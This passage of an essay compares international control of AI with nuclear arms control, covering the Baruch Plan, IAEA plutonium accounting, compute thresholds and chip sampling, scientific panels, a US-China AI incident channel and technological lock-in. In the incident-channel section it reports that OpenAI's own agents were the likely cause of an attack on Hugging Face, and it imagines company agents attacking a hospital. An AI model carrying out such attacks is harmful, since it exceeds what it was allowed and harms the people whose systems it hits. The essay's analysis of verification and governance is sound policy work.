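| Mines and plants | An international authority owns all the mines and dangerous plants | The authority runs the dangerous plants, and private firms may mine and refine | Countries keep their own |
| Early steps | The authority starts work, and the United States hands over its bombs and plants in phases | A survey of Soviet resources | Every country destroys its bombs within three months |
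| Violations | Other countries have facilities of their own to fall back on | Swift punishment that no country can veto | Each country's own laws set the penalty, and the Security Council veto applies |

In December 1946, ten countries voted for the Baruch Plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949. The world had fewer than 20 atomic bombs in 1947 and more than 10,000 nuclear weapons by 1959.

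Baruch and Gromyko argued mostly about the veto. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that critics at the time saw how little the veto mattered. If a country broke the treaty and began building bombs, the others could still respond, including by war, whatever the Security Council decided.

The order of the steps mattered much more. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, compared the negotiation to a card game in which the Soviet Union's only two cards were American ignorance of its uranium and of its scientific progress. Baruch wanted the Soviet Union to reveal both before the United States gave up anything, and the United States could then have withdrawn. Gromyko's plan had the opposite fault, since the Americans would have destroyed their bombs before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was building.

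A fairer order would still have left what political scientists call the trade-off between transparency and security. Any inspection thorough enough to reassure the United States would have seemed dangerous to the Soviet Union. If a hidden bomb factory were equally likely to be at any of 100 sites, inspectors would have to visit 90 of them to have a 90 per cent chance of finding it. They would also learn what was at 90 places that the Soviet Union would want to hide from American bombers.

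Neither government wanted an agreement enough to accept such risks. Stalin was committed to building a bomb and opposed foreign inspectors. Many American officials thought their monopoly would last for years. According to a joke in wartime Washington, the Russians could not deliver a bomb in a suitcase because they did not know how to make a suitcase. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that better negotiators would probably not have saved the plan. They also warn that a single case can show how such talks fail but not how often.

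People who want AI treaties have drawn different lessons from the failure. *Cold War to Code War*, by ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on AI, blames countries' reluctance to give up sovereignty and argues for agreements that make giving it up politically easier. It also cites the SALT agreements of the 1970s, in which the two superpowers limited some weapons while remaining enemies. Signore Galilei's blog post *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) suggests that limited, targeted enforcement may be more practical than a single world monopoly, and the later history of nuclear control supports this view.

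### Counting plutonium

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, checks that countries do not divert nuclear material from peaceful uses to weapons. It does not own mines or run power stations. Los Alamos National Laboratory counts such safeguards as part of the Baruch Plan's legacy, since the plan had proposed inspection on a scale nobody had tried before.

The method is close to bookkeeping. For each plant and period, inspectors calculate

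material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

If a plant starts with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 100 kg, ships 80 kg and has 517 kg left, 3 kg are missing. The missing plutonium may be stuck in the pipes, or the scales may be slightly wrong. The IAEA compares such gaps with a "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which someone could make a first bomb, which is 8 kg for plutonium.

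The method works less well at large plants. If a plant handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and its measurements are uncertain by 1 per cent, the uncertainty is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. Inspectors therefore also use cameras, seals and dust samples. The accounts cover only what inspectors know about. After the Gulf War of 1991, they discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme, partly at undeclared sites, and the IAEA then sought wider rights to look for undeclared work. The IAEA can also lose track of declared material, as it did in Iran after Israel and the United States bombed nuclear sites there in June 2025.

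Most countries accept these inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which allows five countries to keep nuclear weapons. The IAEA has no power to make those five disarm. They include the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, so if the same system were copied exactly for AI, inspections would cover every country except those most likely to build superintelligence.

### Computing power as the controlled material

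In May 2023 OpenAI's leaders wrote that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for superintelligence. Their proposed agency, modelled on the nuclear one, would inspect any project above a certain level of capability or computing power, order audits and limit what companies could release. As of October 2026 no such agency existed, and companies submitted to outside evaluation voluntarily.

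Under most proposals for inspecting AI, inspectors would measure computing power, because advanced chips are physical objects that only a few companies can make, and a large data centre is hard to hide. Laws already set thresholds based on the amount of calculation used to train a model. The European Union presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations could pose a systemic risk, and a Californian law of 2025 sets its threshold at 10²⁶. An order by President Biden also required companies to report training runs above 10²⁶, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

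An inspector would look for a group of chips that is easily large enough to notice. If one advanced chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second, 10²⁶ calculations take roughly 29,000 chips running for 100 days.

The computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023 that chips should occasionally save a record of the model they are training. Inspectors could then examine a sample of chips and compare the records with the developer's account of the training. If a company secretly used 1 per cent of its chips for a banned project, a random sample of 300 would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them. Sampling chips is much less intrusive than visiting 90 military sites out of 100. But it works only for chips that inspectors know about, so it would miss a secret data centre, as the IAEA missed Iraq's secret sites.

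The bigger weakness is that the same amount of computing power becomes more dangerous as algorithms improve. Eight kilograms of plutonium will be enough for a bomb in 2050, as it was in 1950. Cunningham and colleagues estimated that algorithmic efficiency triples each year. If that continues, a project that needs 29,000 chips today would need about 1,100 in three years. Rendall and colleagues expect that in the long run people could develop superintelligence on widely available hardware. Regulators could keep lowering the threshold, but each reduction would regulate more harmless users. Controls on computing are therefore better suited to delaying dangerous AI than to prohibiting it permanently.

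### Panels of scientists

Governments also need to agree on the facts. On climate they rely on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which does no research of its own and assesses what others have published. Its main reports take shape in stages:

1. Governments approve an outline and nominate experts, from whom the panel's elected officers choose the authors.
2. The authors review the published research and write a draft.
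3. Other experts comment on it, and then experts and governments comment on a second draft. The authors have to answer every comment.
4. Government delegates meet the authors and approve the summary line by line. Scientists can refuse changes that contradict the evidence.

The IPCC's 2021 report on the physical science had 234 authors, cited more than 14,000 papers and drew more than 78,000 comments. The report used fixed terms for probability, such as "very likely" for at least 90 per cent, which avoids the confusion that Sherman Kent found among his intelligence analysts. Governments approve the summary line by line, which is slow and makes the language cautious, but they then find it hard to reject.

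The British prime minister Rishi Sunak named the IPCC as his inspiration when he proposed a global panel on AI in October 2023. His proposal led to the International AI Safety Report, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The first full edition appeared in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. About 30 countries nominated advisers, but governments do not approve the text line by line. This allows the report to come out every year, which is necessary because its evidence goes out of date so quickly, but it also means that no government is committed to the findings.

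In August 2025, the United Nations created a separate body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity and write a yearly summary that doesn't recommend policies. The General Assembly appointed the first members in February 2026, with the United States voting against. The panel's mandate excludes military uses, so it can't examine some of the dangers that worry the *Bulletin* most.

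Both AI panels rely heavily on published research, which is a weakness because companies hold much of the best evidence about their newest systems and decide what to release. By contrast, anyone can measure carbon dioxide in the air. Even perfect evidence would not be enough to reduce the risk, since the IPCC has been very successful at establishing that people are warming the planet, yet emissions have risen for most of its existence.

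### The incident channel

On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China. Axios reported the agreement that month. China's statement called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The next exchange is due by November, so it is too early to judge how well the channel or the dialogue works.

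The obvious precedent is the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after messages in the Cuban missile crisis had taken hours to arrive. In 1971 the two countries also agreed to tell each other about accidents that might start a nuclear war. These agreements made it easier for one side to explain a frightening event before the other reacted to it. They required no inspections and little trust, but they also removed no weapons. The new channel closely resembles the hotline, but that does not show that the negotiators copied it.

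An AI channel has a problem that the hotline did not, because a government normally knows when it has launched a missile but may not know when a company's AI agents have launched an attack. The attack on Hugging Face began on 11 July, and OpenAI identified its own agents as the likely cause only on 20 July. If an American company's agents attacked a Chinese hospital, Beijing might discover the attack before Washington did. The channel will therefore be only as fast as companies are at detecting attacks and reporting them to their governments. The two countries would also have to agree on what counts as an incident, since automated programs routinely probe systems on the internet.

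### Where the comparison fails

Zaidi and Dafoe list many differences between AI and early nuclear technology, and most of them make control harder. The most basic is that AI is software. Unlike uranium, a trained model is a file that can be sent over the internet, and once a company has published it, no inspector can collect all the copies. Supporters of control reply that they would act earlier, on the chips and the training, and require companies to guard the file. This is a reasonable answer for the largest models, but it doesn't address the models that people can already download, and the selection available to download gets better every year.

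Private companies lead the development of AI, whereas governments owned the early nuclear programmes. A treaty between governments would have to bind firms that compete with each other, employ people from many countries and earn a great deal from the technology. However, governments already inspect private companies that make medicines, aircraft and nuclear fuel, and there are only a few leading AI developers to inspect. Private ownership may help a little with verification, because customers, investors and former employees talk about what a company is doing.

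There is also no agreed threshold for computing, and the European and Californian ones differ by a factor of ten. Physics determines roughly how much plutonium a bomb needs, but nobody knows how much computing makes an AI system dangerous, or even whether computing is the right thing to measure. A limit can still be useful if it is only a convention, as speed limits are. The IAEA's 8 kg of plutonium is also a convention, and some experts think a skilled designer would need much less. But regulators would first have to agree on what an AI limit is meant to prevent, which is already clear for plutonium.

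Zaidi and Dafoe note that a country gains little from more nuclear weapons once it can reliably strike back, while there is no obvious point at which better AI stops being useful. That makes it harder to persuade a government that its AI is good enough. AI has also had no equivalent of Hiroshima, a visible example that leaves nobody in doubt about the danger.

Some differences make agreement on AI easier than agreement on the bomb was. Today's great powers know far more about each other than the United States and the Soviet Union did in 1946, and their economic systems are less opposed. In a commentary for the defence institute RUSI, the former British defence secretary Browne (2026) adds that no state has an interest in a technology that nobody can control, so all states should in principle be able to agree to prohibit superintelligence. This gives them a better basis for a treaty than they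 had with the bomb, which was valuable to whoever had it. But only governments that expect to lose control have this reason to agree. A government that trusts its own engineers to keep control will see the prohibition much as Stalin saw the Baruch Plan, as an attempt to deny it a powerful technology.

### Getting locked in

Timing also makes control difficult. In *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026), Matthew Rendall examines how the world came to adopt nuclear weapons and then failed to get rid of them. He attributes this partly to the Collingridge dilemma. When a technology is new, people disagree about whether it is dangerous, and by the time they agree, so much depends on it that it is hard to remove. In 1946 Truman was only half persuaded of the danger of nuclear weapons, and Stalin apparently not at all. By the time most people recognised the danger, armies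 and alliances relied on the bomb.

The rest of Rendall's explanation concerns rare disasters. Many people believe that nuclear weapons make major wars less frequent, but that a war would be far worse if deterrence failed. If the chance of failure is 0.5 per cent a year, a president who serves four years faces a risk of about 2 per cent and enjoys the benefits of deterrence in the meantime. Over 200 years, the risk is 63 per cent. Each leader, and each generation, can reasonably decide to leave the problem to the next. In his summary, *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*, Rendall cites surveys in which many Americans and Russians thought a nuclear war might well kill them, yet few named it among their country's biggest problems. They saw it as distant and beyond their influence.

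Rendall concludes that nuclear deterrence will fail sooner or later. This follows only if the yearly risk of failure stays above some minimum. If that risk began at 0.5 per cent and halved every decade, the total risk would never exceed about 10 per cent. His argument therefore supports steadily reducing the risk as much as it supports abolishing nuclear weapons.

Rendall says only that the pattern may "possibly" apply to AI. He doubts the common view that superintelligence would be a single dangerous transition, after which either the problem is solved or it is too late, because making AI safe may take continual work and a solution may not last. He borrows an image from Yudkowsky and Nate Soares in which companies climb a ladder in the dark. Each rung brings five times as much money, but the top one explodes and kills everyone, and nobody knows which rung that is. A company that cares mostly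 about the near future would always be tempted to climb one more.

Companies and governments already depend on the AI in use today and would resist giving it up, so lock-in has begun. Nobody yet has superintelligence, so a limit on building it would take away hopes and investments but no system that a hospital or an army relies on. By Rendall's reasoning, a limit is therefore easiest to agree on now, although governments also have the least evidence now that they need one.
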